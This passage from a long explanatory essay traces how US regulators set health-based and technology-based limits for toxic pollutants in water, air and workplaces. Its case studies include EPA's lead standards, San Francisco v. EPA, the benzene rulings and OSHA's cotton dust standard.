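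The courts would have allowed EPA to proceed on slender evidence. The agency did issue standards for a few of the nine pollutants, and a federal appeals court upheld those it reviewed. For the pesticides endrin and toxaphene, the court accepted EPA's tests on the pinfish, a species that did not live in the waters concerned. It also accepted EPA's estimate of the long-term safe dose, which was the short-term lethal dose divided by 100, and its assumption that the river would dilute toxaphene 300 times and endrin 375 times. Houck reports that one manufacturer, Velsicol, had to cut its discharges from 2.5 pounds a day to 0.005. In the PCB case, the same court upheld a complete ban on discharges while recognising that it might endanger whole industries.

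EPA settled the third lawsuit, *NRDC v. Train*, before these rulings came. Environmentalists had given up hope of progress under section 307, and industry feared that EPA might set a new standard for any of the dozens of pollutants in a single waste stream. In a 1976 consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, EPA agreed to set limits based on the best available technology for 65 pollutants or groups of pollutants in 21 industries. Congress wrote the main terms into law in 1977. EPA kept its power to set health-based standards for toxic discharges but had not used it again by 1991. A nearly identical provision on toxic air pollutants failed in much the same way.

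The decree kept a role for safe levels. It required EPA to publish criteria for how much of each pollutant water could safely contain, and to tighten discharge limits where rivers would still exceed those criteria. By late 1980 the agency had published criteria for 64 of the 65 pollutants. The criteria were only guidance, and EPA could publish them without first deciding what any factory had to do.

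Technology-based limits for toxic pollutants also took longer than the parties had hoped. EPA's administrator, Douglas Costle, told Congress in 1980 that the agency had no technical or economic history for many industries. For others, it could not measure the toxic pollutants accurately enough to tell how much a treatment removed, and it had no long-term performance data. By early 1982, Reed reports, EPA had proposed rules for 13 industries and completed one.

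EPA eventually required large reductions in more than 100 toxic compounds across 24 major industries, but Houck thinks that many limits were much weaker than the best technology could achieve. For makers of organic chemicals and plastics, EPA first proposed limits based on controlling each process separately. After a joint study with the industry's trade association, it accepted weaker limits based on treating the combined waste at the end of the pipe. More than a quarter of the industry already discharged nothing, and 36 plants recycled their waste, yet EPA did not require recycling even at new plants until a court ordered it to reconsider. The industry challenged the limits anyway, in a case with an administrative record of 600,000 pages. Houck concludes that the limits depended as much on what an industry would accept as on what it could achieve.

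### San Francisco v. EPA

Permit writers continued to use stream standards in a simpler way. After listing specific limits, they added a general condition that the discharge must not cause or contribute to a breach of standards in the river, lake or sea it flows into. This let a regulator protect the water without working out what the permit holder had to do. On 4 March 2025, the Supreme Court ended this practice by five votes to four in *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA*.

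The case concerned the city's Oceanside plant, which treats sewage and stormwater and discharges into the Pacific. Its 2019 permit added two general conditions. One prohibited any discharge that would contribute to a violation of a water quality standard, and the other prohibited creating pollution, contamination or nuisance as defined by state law. The city objected that it could meet every specific requirement in the permit and still face enormous penalties.

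Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion holds that the Clean Water Act (CWA) does not authorise these conditions, which it calls "end-result" provisions. Alito writes, in a passage reproduced in Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, that EPA is responsible for determining what steps a permit holder must take to meet the standards, and that "[i]f the EPA does what the CWA demands, water quality will not suffer."

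*San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, summarises Alito's reasoning. The Act allows limits needed to "implement" stream standards, and Alito took this to mean rules that lead to the desired result, not a demand for the result itself. Before 1972 the law held polluters liable when the receiving water fell below standard, and Congress then replaced that approach with direct restrictions on discharges. The Act also protects anyone who obeys the terms of a permit, and this protection would be worth little if a drop in water quality could itself break those terms. The Act contains no method for dividing blame when dozens or hundreds of polluters share the same water.

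The imaginary river from the first section illustrates that last problem. If its three factories each release 30 kg of solvent Q a day, together they exceed the 70 kg the river can carry, but an end-result permit does not specify how much each must cut. Under the ruling, the regulator must divide the 70 kg among them and write a limit or specific precautions into each permit. San Francisco itself was a poor example of the problem. Ellen Kohler of the University of Pennsylvania notes in *Shifting the Burden of Dirty Waters* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that Oceanside was the only plant discharging into that part of the ocean.

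Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson. She argued that the clause on stricter limits exists to keep discharges from violating stream standards, so EPA could tell a permit holder not to violate them. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Rejects EPA Sewage Permits in San Francisco Win* (2025) reports that she also stressed that EPA falls back on such conditions when it lacks the information to write specific ones. San Francisco had repeatedly failed to update its plan for controlling sewer overflows. Without these conditions, she warned, EPA might have to delay or refuse permits that cities and businesses need. Alito replied that regulators routinely used end-result conditions even when permit holders had supplied all the information they needed, and that EPA had the expertise and resources to write specific conditions.

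The majority and the dissent agree that someone must work out which discharges a body of water can tolerate. The majority assigns the task to EPA, or to the state agency that issues the permit, while the dissent would have let the regulator leave part of it to the discharger. The operators of a sewage works usually know their pipes and waste better than a federal official does, which favours the dissent, but they may know little about what neighbouring dischargers release. Alito cited no evidence that EPA had the necessary resources, and Jones Day (2025), another law firm, noted that about one-third of permit renewals were already behind schedule when the court ruled.

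The ruling left stream standards in force. It rejected the city's broader argument that every limit in a permit must directly restrict what comes out of the pipe, so regulators may still require specific practices. The majority relied on Congress's decision to abandon the pre-1972 system, but regulators who want to enforce a stream standard must now model the stream and divide the pollution load among dischargers, the same tasks that made that system difficult.

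In 2026 EPA proposed to remove an end-result condition from its general permit for construction sites. *EPA Proposes 2027 Construction General Permit for Public Comment* (2026), by Beveridge & Diamond, the firm that represented San Francisco, describes the replacement as a set of conditions on the discharge itself, such as a ban on floating, settled or suspended solids. An inspector can check the outflow for these solids without studying the river, but a dissolved poison like Q would leave no solids to find.

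California's regional water boards have also stopped putting end-result conditions in many permits. But the state's water boards believe the ruling does not apply to the storm sewers of large cities, according to a presentation by CEAC (2025), an association of California county engineers. Older permits still contain the conditions, and environmental groups continue to sue over them. In May 2025 a federal district court in California held that the conditions could still be enforced, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Water Issues on the Horizon in the Second Half of 2026* (2026).

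## Air pollution: safe levels for common and toxic pollutants from 1970

A year before he asked the Senate to base water pollution limits on technology, Muskie persuaded it to put health first in limiting air pollution. Curtis Moore, a former Senate lawyer, quotes Muskie's speech on the Clean Air Act of 1970 in *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, an article critical of later changes to the law. According to Moore, Muskie said that Congress should establish what people's health required, even if industries then had to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

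The Act set up two health-based programmes. One covers common pollutants that come from many kinds of source, of which there are now six: ozone, particles, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and lead. EPA sets a national ambient standard for each, and the states decide how much each existing source must cut. The other covered toxic pollutants, such as asbestos and benzene, which are less widespread but more potent. For these, EPA had to set emission limits for the plants themselves. The law required an "adequate" margin of safety for common pollutants and an "ample" one for toxic pollutants. By 1990 EPA had national standards for all six common pollutants but had regulated only seven toxic ones.

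### How EPA sets a national standard

EPA first lists a pollutant and reviews the science on its effects. EPA's administrator then chooses the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. According to a 1970 Senate report, the standard should protect sensitive groups, such as young children, but EPA should consider a representative sample of each group rather than its most vulnerable member.

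EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2008) explains that the agency creates this margin by making cautious choices throughout the calculation, for example about how long the averaging period for measurements should be. EPA does not divide a safe level by a fixed factor, as it does for a reference dose.

The Act requires EPA to review each standard every five years. Agency scientists summarise hundreds or thousands of studies, and staff then set out options for the administrator. An independent committee of seven, with extra specialists for each pollutant, comments on the drafts. The Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead* reports that EPA rarely meets the five-year schedule and often begins a review only after someone sues.

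### Why EPA may not consider cost

Other parts of the Clean Air Act require EPA to consider cost, but the section on national air quality standards does not mention cost. When the Lead Industries Association challenged the 1978 lead standard, a federal appeals court held in 1980 that EPA could not consider economic or technological feasibility in setting such a standard. The Supreme Court agreed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), holding that the Act "unambiguously bars cost considerations".

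The Court also rejected industry's argument that EPA should count the damage that compliance costs can do to people's health. But it held that a standard must be neither more nor less stringent than necessary, so EPA cannot choose zero just to be safe. If a pollutant has no known harmless level, the administrator must decide how much harm to allow without considering the cost of preventing more.

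Cost can still influence how quickly the air becomes clean. When EPA (1978) announced the lead standard, its administrator, Douglas Costle, said some metal smelters might be unable to meet it for technical or economic reasons. He promised to look for ways to avoid a major disruption of the industry and said EPA might ask Congress to change the Act.

### Working out the 1978 lead standard

EPA had not planned to set a national standard for lead. About 90 per cent of the lead Americans released into the air came from car exhaust, and the agency preferred to reduce the lead in petrol. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 1975 and won. EPA listed lead in March 1976 and issued its standard in October 1978. EPA's *National Primary and Secondary Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (1978) calculates the standard by working back from the amount of lead in a child's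 blood to the amount in the air.

EPA chose children aged one to five as the most sensitive group, because lead affects them more than adults and they play in contaminated dirt. At 15 to 20 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, doctors could detect a chemical sign that lead was interfering with the production of haem, which blood needs to carry oxygen. Anaemia appeared at 40 and damage to mental abilities at 50. EPA set the maximum safe level for a child at 30. Ten commenters objected that the early chemical change was not a harm, but EPA replied that the change grew steadily worse with the dose and that doctors should act before a child became ill.

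Since some children absorb more lead than others, the average had to be well below 30. EPA calculated that an average of 15 would keep 99.5 per cent of children below the maximum. It attributed 12 of those 15 micrograms to food, water, paint and other sources besides air, which left 3 for air pollution. Studies suggested that each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air added about 2 micrograms to each decilitre of blood. The limit for air was therefore:

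(15 − 12) ÷ 2 = 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre

The evidence for attributing 12 to sources other than air was weak. Where the air contained little lead, studies had found average blood lead levels of 10.2 to 14.4 in children. Studies that traced the lead in a few adults' blood to its source implied a figure of about 10. EPA believed that in many communities, sources other than air might already push the average above 15, so that even lead-free air would not have met the target. EPA still chose 12 and left it to other public health programmes to reduce exposure from those sources to that level. The agency admitted that a larger figure would have produced an "exceptionally stringent standard" that did not address the main source of exposure.

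EPA also had to assume a value for the geometric standard deviation, which measures how widely blood levels vary among children. Recent data from New York City gave 1.4 to 1.5, but EPA used 1.3 because it thought that measurement error explained part of the variation. A wider spread would have required a lower average to keep 99.5 per cent of children below 30.

The following table repeats the calculation with other figures from the evidence EPA considered.

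| Assumption | Target average in blood | Share from other sources | Blood-to-air ratio | Limit for air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As EPA adopted it | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Other sources contribute less | 15 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Other sources contribute more | 15 | 14.4 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Air adds less lead to blood | 15 | 12 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Spread among children is 1.4 | 12.6 | 12 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Spread among children is 1.5 | 10.6 | 12 | 2 | None low enough |

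Raising the contribution from other sources by a fifth, from 12 to 14.4, cuts the limit by four-fifths, because the lead calculation subtracts one uncertain number from another of similar size. The limit for the imaginary solvent Q changed only in proportion to an error in the animal study. Twenty industry commenters wanted a limit of 5 for lead. The formula would give 5 if other sources contributed 10 and the ratio were 1, although no commenter had challenged the figure of 12. Lead was an unusually favourable case, since EPA had blood measurements from thousands of people and considered the evidence as extensive as for any other air pollutant it regulated.

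### The cut to 0.15 in 2008

In 2008 EPA reduced the limit to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, a tenth of the old one. New studies had linked lead to lower IQ in children whose blood contained far less than 30 micrograms per decilitre. They also indicated that each additional microgram did more damage at low levels than at high ones. In 2005 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had said that nobody had identified a safe level of lead in young children's blood.

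EPA could therefore no longer start from a safe blood level. It estimated instead how many IQ points children would lose, on average, if they lived near a source of lead and breathed air at the limit. It multiplied the limit by the amount that airborne lead adds to blood, and then by the loss of IQ for each microgram in the blood:

0.15 × 7 × 1.75 = about 1.8 IQ points

The 1.75 is the median from four studies of children whose blood lead levels were closest to those of American children at the time. The ratio had risen from 2 to 7, partly because newer studies counted more of the ways airborne lead reaches children, including dust they swallow. Using 7 in the 1978 formula would alone have lowered the old limit to about 0.43.

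The administrator, Stephen Johnson, chose a loss of 2 IQ points as the benchmark. Of the limits EPA compared, 0.15 was the highest that kept the estimated loss below 2 points; a limit of 0.20 gave a loss of about 2.5. The agency acknowledged that public health experts had no accepted rule for how much IQ loss to allow, and that ideally there would be no loss. It also considered ratios from 5 to 10 plausible, so the estimated loss at a limit of 0.15 ranged from 1.3 to 2.6 points. EPA wrote that the evidence provided no "bright line" for a single correct level. The evidence strongly supported tightening the standard, but the exact figure depended on Johnson's choice of 2 points.

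The review ran from November 2004 to October 2008, and EPA began it only after an environmental group sued. Fifteen specialists joined the seven members of the scientific committee, which advised a limit no higher than 0.2. EPA had considered limits of 0.5 to 1.5 in an earlier review but proposed no change, so the 1978 standard lasted 30 years. EPA also had little information about exposure. In 2008 at least 24 states, including some with major sources of lead, had no monitors for lead in the air. EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2016) left the limit at 0.15.

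### From a national standard to a factory's limit

Once a national standard is in force, EPA uses measurements to identify areas where the air exceeds it, and each state then writes a plan to clean up its own areas. *Problems in Attempting to Translate Statutory Standards into Emission Limitations* (Silver, 1976) describes how state officials measured the air and used an EPA-approved model to work out limits for each existing source. Water officials had also struggled to translate standards into limits for each source before 1972.

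A 1967 law asked the states to set ambient air standards once the federal government had published the science, but gave the government no deadline. The government never finished publishing it, and the states adopted no controls under the law. Congress responded in the 1970 Act by imposing deadlines and requiring EPA to set the standards.

Even so, years of lawsuits followed. Many firms wanted to build taller chimneys or shut down temporarily when pollution was high, because this cost much less than installing controls. Tall chimneys spread pollution over a larger area without reducing the amount. In a 1974 case about Georgia's plan, a federal appeals court held that states must require firms to cut emissions as far as feasible and could rely on dispersal only if that was not enough. The Supreme Court later reversed the decision on other grounds, but other appeals courts took a similar view.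 Silver points out that this rule could make a firm pay for cleaner air than the national standards required. Economists make the same complaint about technology-based limits.

Congress also left the states less to do by setting national emission limits for new cars and telling EPA to base limits for new factories on the best demonstrated technology. These limits reduced pollution even where a state's model was wrong or its plan was late. The programme for common pollutants therefore had health-based goals but depended partly on technology-based limits to reach them.

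### How much cleaner the air became

Lead emissions in the United States fell by more than 99 per cent, from 224,100 tons in 1970 to 1,300 in 2007. The concentration of lead in the air fell by 94 per cent between 1980 and 2007. But the Congressional Research Service attributes little of this success to the national standard. Emissions had already fallen by about 40 per cent when EPA set the standard in 1978, and EPA did not identify the areas that exceeded it until 1991, after most of the reduction had occurred.

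Most of the reduction in lead was a side effect of limits on other pollutants from cars. In 1970 the president of General Motors told Muskie that the company did not know how to meet the proposed limits in time. Carmakers eventually met them by fitting catalytic converters, after Congress had relaxed the deadline and one of the three limits. Leaded petrol ruins a converter, so EPA required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, and later banned lead in petrol for cars. Congress had set the car limits to protect health, but they worked as technology-forcing emission limits, and they reduced lead without anyone having to calculate how much of it a child could safely absorb.

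Results for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, were mixed. The 1977 amendments to the Act required all areas to meet the standards by the end of 1982, with extensions to 1987 for some. The latest data available in 1989, from 1983 to 1985, showed that 76 areas, with about 130 million inhabitants, still exceeded the ozone standard. Moore nevertheless reports that city air had improved since 1970 and that breaches of the standards had become rarer and less severe, although Americans were driving nearly a trillion more miles a year. These trends don't distinguish the effect of the national standards from that of the limits on cars and new factories.

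### The fine-particle standard in 2026

Fine particles, known as PM2.5, are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. In February 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. An earlier administrator had kept it at 12 in 2020. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that the scientific committee unanimously considered 12 inadequate. Most members favoured a limit from 8 to 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11.

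Several states and industry groups challenged the new limit, and after the change of president EPA also asked the court to strike it down. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the agency argued that it had exceeded its authority and acted unreasonably by failing to consider cost. On 26 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously rejected these arguments and upheld the limit. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) concludes that the ruling confirms that EPA can revise a standard before the five-year review is due if new science emerges. EPA can still try to weaken the limit, but only by writing a new rule.

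The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. EPA has not finished determining which areas exceed the 2024 limit. It had told the court that it was due to do so by 7 February 2026, but Jones reported in November that the agency now faced a deadline in 2027. States write their clean-up plans after EPA makes this determination, so the areas with the dirtiest air do not yet have plans under the 2024 limit.

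### Why "ample margin of safety" stalled toxic regulation

For toxic pollutants, the 1970 Act set a much faster timetable. Once EPA listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 days to make them final, unless it found that the pollutant was not hazardous. The limits had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health".

Hundreds of toxic substances in the air may be dangerous, but EPA listed only eight in 20 years. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under Section 112* (1994) gives the dates: asbestos, beryllium and mercury in 1971, vinyl chloride in 1975, benzene in 1977, radioactive substances in 1979, inorganic arsenic in 1980 and coke oven emissions in 1984. By 1990 EPA had issued limits for all of these except coke oven emissions, but only for certain kinds of plant.

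Carcinogens were the main difficulty. EPA assumed that they posed some risk at any level of exposure, so environmental groups argued that an ample margin of safety meant no emissions. Industry replied that EPA should consider what was technically and economically feasible. The Senate bill would have allowed emissions only if they were shown to pose no threat to health, while the House bill would have had regulators consider cost and technology for new plants. The final Act gave no explicit instruction on whether to consider cost and feasibility.

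Garrett and Winner (1992), two lawyers at a Washington firm, write in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* that a rule of zero exposure would have put many major American industries out of business. EPA was unwilling to shut them down, but a limit that allowed for cost might not have survived a lawsuit. Since listing a pollutant started the timetable for setting a limit on it, the agency had good reason to list as few as possible. Its officials blamed an "unsatisfactory statute", and the administrator asked Congress for technology-based standards instead.

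According to Garrett and Winner, regulation was also delayed because many observers thought toxic emissions mainly endangered workers, whom another agency already protected. Few people knew how much factories released until 1989, when EPA published the first national inventory of toxic releases, in which industry reported emitting about 2.7 billion pounds a year into the air. Estimates of the harm still varied widely. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* gives two ranges for the annual cancer deaths that toxic air pollution might cause, 300 to 1,500 and 1,000 to 3,000.

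### The 1987 vinyl chloride ruling

Factories use vinyl chloride to make PVC plastic, and it causes cancer in humans. EPA did not know whether any level of exposure was safe, so it set a limit that plants could meet with the best available technology, which would cut emissions by 95 per cent. NRDC sued, arguing that EPA could consider only health and must therefore require zero emissions. In 1987 the full federal appeals court in Washington rejected both positions in *NRDC v. EPA*.

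The court required EPA to set a limit in two steps. EPA first had to decide what level was safe, without considering cost or technology. The administrator had to judge which risks were "acceptable in the world in which we live", so a safe level could still carry some risk. EPA then had to decide how much further to reduce emissions to provide an ample margin of safety. At this stage it could consider cost, feasibility and the uncertainty of the science.

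As a result, EPA could consider cost when setting the "ample" margin for toxic pollutants, but not the "adequate" margin for common pollutants. Moore regards the ruling as a retreat from Muskie's intention, because many people had understood the law to require zero or near-zero emissions. But that reading had done little for people living near toxic sources, because it made EPA reluctant to regulate at all. The ruling allowed the agency to set limits above zero, though the judges left the agency to decide what risk was acceptable.

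### The benzene rule and its two marks

EPA answered that question in a 1989 rule on benzene, a solvent and component of petrol that causes leukaemia. It had suggested four ways to define an acceptable risk. Two would limit the most exposed person's lifetime risk of cancer, one to 1 in 10,000 and the other to 1 in 1,000,000. The third would allow no more than one fatal cancer a year in the whole exposed population. Under the fourth, EPA would weigh all the evidence case by case, while presuming that the most exposed person's risk should not exceed 1 in 10,000.

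These tests can rank the same plants differently. Suppose one plant exposes 50 neighbours to a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 5,000, and another exposes 5 million people to a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. Over those lifetimes, the first would cause an average of 0.01 cancer cases and the second would cause five. A limit on individual risk of 1 in 10,000 would restrict only the first plant, although the second would cause 500 times as many cancers.

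EPA adopted a modified version of the case-by-case approach. It would normally consider a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 acceptable for the most exposed person. To provide the ample margin of safety, it would then try to bring as many people as possible to a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,000,000, taking cost and feasibility into account. To set a limit between these two levels, EPA would need to know how toxic the substance is, what controls could achieve, and what they cost. A regulator setting this kind of health-based standard therefore needs much of the same knowledge as one setting a technology-based standard.

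The risk figures depended on cautious models. EPA usually assumed that the most exposed person stayed next to the plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. Critics said this exaggerated the danger. The assumption meant that EPA did not need to know where people actually spent their time, but also that a figure of "1 in 10,000" did not measure anyone's real risk.

### Why the programme for common pollutants achieved more

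The large number of toxic pollutants made it much harder to set safe levels for them. The lead review involved 22 outside advisers and took almost four years. Congress listed 189 toxic pollutants in 1990. If EPA had spent as long on each one as it did on lead, reviewing six at a time, it would have needed 126 years. EPA also had much better evidence about the common pollutants. It could compare lead levels in the air with those in children's blood, but for many toxic pollutants it had to extrapolate from animal studies and estimate exposure with models.

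The lack of a safe threshold only partly explains the difference, since by 2008 EPA knew of no safe level of lead either, yet it set a limit. How the limits took effect was also important. A strict national standard gave states several years to write plans and decide which sources should cut emissions, and areas that missed a deadline could often get an extension. A toxic limit applied directly to plants, so a limit of zero could close them. EPA could more easily accept an uncertain health-based figure when the figure did not immediately determine whether a factory stayed open.

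Political will is harder to judge, because EPA was reluctant in both programmes. It set the lead standard only after losing a lawsuit, and left it unchanged for three decades. Moore also blames the Reagan administration, which required agencies to send proposed rules to the White House budget office. One former EPA official said the office kept urging the agency to consider costs that the law did not allow it to use in setting air standards. But environmental groups suing over a common pollutant could point to a clear duty, whereas the meaning of the duty to regulate toxic pollutants was disputed until 1987.

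The release inventory increased public pressure for action on toxic pollutants in 1989. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that a Senate committee complained that year that EPA was listing them too slowly. In 1990 Congress wrote the list itself and told EPA to begin with technology-based limits.

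## Workplace chemicals: feasibility and proof of significant risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, protects workers from toxic chemicals. Congress created it under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, when working conditions were killing about 14,500 Americans a year. For toxic substances, the Act requires OSHA to set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers "material impairment of health", even after a whole working life of exposure. The feasibility condition limits what OSHA can demand of industry.

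An earlier draft would have protected workers from "any" impairment. Senator Dominick asked whether that included mosquito bites in Florida, and the Senate changed the word to "material". A separate clause defines every workplace standard as one that is "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. The Supreme Court later heard two cases over these clauses.

*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health*, a 1995 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that the courts divided feasibility into a technological and an economic test. A limit is technologically feasible if the typical firm in an industry can develop and install the necessary controls in most of its operations. OSHA may set a limit that only the most advanced plants have met, or one that requires new technology if there is good evidence that industry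 can develop it in time. A limit is economically feasible if it does not threaten the industry's existence, even if it cuts profits and closes firms that have lagged behind in safety.

OSHA usually sets the limit as an average concentration over an eight-hour shift. Employers may choose how to meet it, but they must use feasible engineering controls, such as ventilation, before relying on respirators.

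### Vinyl chloride in 1974

In October 1974 OSHA limited vinyl chloride in workplace air to 1 part per million, although no plant had yet shown how to reach that level. Manufacturers had said they could not meet the limit and that it would threaten most of their plants. OSHA's own technical consultant had also thought it infeasible, and put the cost at about $1 billion. OSHA gave firms up to seven years to install all the engineering controls.

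The industry complied within 18 months and spent $228 million to $278 million doing so. Production capacity fell only modestly. Most of the improvement came from measures OSHA had expected, such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation, modifying reactors and automating processes. But within a year of the rule, manufacturers had also commercialised a stripping process that reduced exposure and made PVC production more efficient. Its developers earned money by licensing it.

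Industry challenged the limit, and a federal appeals court confirmed that OSHA could require companies to develop new technology if it had enough evidence. But OSHA had rejected its consultant's advice without publishing its own cost estimate.

### Benzene and the demand for a significant risk

OSHA adopted a limit of 10 ppm for benzene in 1971, taking it from a voluntary national standard. Federal researchers considered that level sufficient to prevent the non-cancerous blood diseases that benzene causes, but evidence was growing that it also caused leukaemia. In 1977 the researchers reported at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who had worked with benzene at two Ohio plants in the 1940s. Their report wrongly put most exposures at 15 ppm or less, and OSHA later conceded that the study did not show leukaemia at levels below 25 ppm.

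OSHA did not think it needed such evidence. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as feasible. So in February 1978 it reduced the limit for benzene to 1 ppm. The agency said it could not construct a dose-response relation for low exposures, so it did not estimate how many lives the new limit would save.

OSHA estimated that its benzene standard would require industry to invest about $266 million in engineering controls, and to spend around $200 million in the first year and $34 million annually after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. The initial cost per protected worker would range from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 in one part of petroleum refining.

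A federal appeals court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit because the agency had not shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. In July 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the result for a different reason in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene decision. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality (the largest group of justices on the winning side), reasoned that a standard can be "reasonably necessary" to make a workplace safe only if the workplace is unsafe to begin with. A workplace can be safe without being free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show that exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk, and that a new limit would reduce it.

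Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene killed one person in 1,000, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to choose a threshold between them. He wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and could require medical tests for workers exposed below the limit to check whether it was low enough.

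Industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and the plurality feared that if OSHA did not have to prove significant risk, its policy would let it impose enormous costs for each one, with little benefit. Stevens also noted that OSHA had not followed its own reasoning consistently, because it had excused employers from monitoring and medical examinations where benzene was below 0.5 ppm.

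The evidence at or below 10 ppm was thin. A study by Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been expected. The three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm, but they had probably worked with other carcinogens. An industry witness calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers.

OSHA rejected this calculation as too low, but it might have been able to use industry's own upper estimate to argue that the risk was significant. If the same 30,000 people worked for 45 years, two deaths every six years would amount to 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000. That is half the risk in Stevens's example, but many of these workers breathed much less than the 10 ppm the law allowed, so someone exposed to the full 10 ppm would have faced a higher risk. Under its policy, however, OSHA had no reason to make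 this argument.

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by three others. Leukaemia can take from two to more than 20 years to appear, and few workplaces had kept records of past exposure. Employers had only recently been required to reduce benzene to about 10 ppm, so direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm would not exist for years. Marshall warned that the plurality had placed the "burden of medical uncertainty squarely on the shoulders of the American worker". He thought that demanding numbers would either paralyse OSHA or force it to present speculative assumptions to the public as knowledge.

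Only four of the nine justices endorsed the significant-risk test. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic policy choice to the agency. The test nevertheless became law in practice, and OSHA still applied it in a 2025 notice about benzene.

### The return to 1 ppm

OSHA took seven more years to restore the 1 ppm limit. Unions went to court to make the agency act faster, and the D.C. Circuit treated benzene's significant health risks as undisputed in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* (1986). The legal limit was still 10 ppm. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) reduced it to 1 ppm from 10 December 1987, with a limit of 5 ppm for short exposures.

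By then researchers had better dose-response evidence. *Benzene and leukemia*, published while the limit was still 10 ppm, grouped workers by total exposure (concentration multiplied by years). Leukaemia deaths were 9 per cent above the expected number in the lowest group, below 40 ppm-years, and 66 times the expected number in the highest, at 400 ppm-years or more. A worker would reach 400 ppm-years after 40 years at 10 ppm, but only 40 ppm-years after the same time at 1 ppm. Across the whole study, leukaemia deaths were about 3.4 times the expected number, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 6.4, so the figures for separate groups are less certain than they look.

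The new risk estimate far exceeded Stevens's example. According to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), in The Synergist, a magazine for workplace health specialists, OSHA predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit of 1 ppm. It did not set a lower limit because it did not consider one feasible. OSHA had also chosen 1 ppm on grounds of feasibility in 1978, so the additional research let it justify regulating but did not change the limit.

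*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, a study from the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 additional deaths from leukaemia, a sixteenfold range. The estimate includes about 370 workers exposed above 10 ppm, whose employers were already breaking the old limit and might have broken a new one. Even so, the lower figure suggests that waiting for better evidence led to additional deaths.

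### Cotton dust and the rejection of cost-benefit balancing

The Benzene decision left open whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits after finding a significant risk. The Supreme Court answered that question a year later, in a case about cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease called byssinosis. OSHA had little difficulty proving the risk. A Senate committee had reported in 1970 that the disease affected as many as 30 per cent of workers in the dustiest rooms of some mills, and that 100,000 active or retired workers had it.

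In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for cotton dust from 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre to 200 for making yarn, 750 for preparing and weaving it, and 500 for other processes. Buscarello (1982), in *Significant Risk and Feasibility*, describes how OSHA chose the figure for yarn. The industry proposed 500, which OSHA thought would protect too few workers, and the textile workers' union proposed 100, which OSHA thought the industry could not achieve. Consultants estimated that an earlier, stricter proposal would cost $2.7 billion, but concluded that it would not seriously threaten the industry as a whole. Under a feasibility test, OSHA needed to know only whether the industry could survive the cost.

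Textile manufacturers argued that a standard's benefits also had to justify its cost. The government and unions replied that Congress had already balanced the two when it wrote the Act. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the government, holding that Congress had put workers' health above every consideration except whether protection was achievable, and had treated the expense as a normal cost of doing business. Marshall had argued similarly in his Benzene dissent that "feasible" ordinarily means achievable and that Congress had written explicit cost-benefit tests into other laws when it wanted them.

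Under the two decisions, OSHA must reduce a risk as far as industry can manage if it proves that the risk is significant, but it can require nothing if the evidence falls slightly short. Firms facing large costs therefore have a strong reason to dispute the risk finding, even if they could easily afford a small improvement.

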